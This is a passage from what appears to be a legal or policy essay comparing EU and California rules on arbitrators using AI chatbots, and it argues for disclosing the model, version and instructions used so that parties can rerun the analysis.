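Conditions like the EU's can address that hidden bias only if someone can measure it. This is realistic for a dedicated product, because the provider can rerun thousands of files and a regulator can ask for the results. It is much less realistic when an arbitrator pastes a file into a general chatbot that nobody has tested for that use. California's rule deals with such arbitrators more directly.

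A legislature could adopt both, and each would work better if arbitrators had to record and disclose the model, version and instructions they used. The homeowner could then run the file through the same model again, or at least ask an expert to do so. California's disclosure rule seems too narrow for this. It covers information from outside the record, so an arbitrator who has a model summarise or analyse only the two sides' documents may not have to disclose that.
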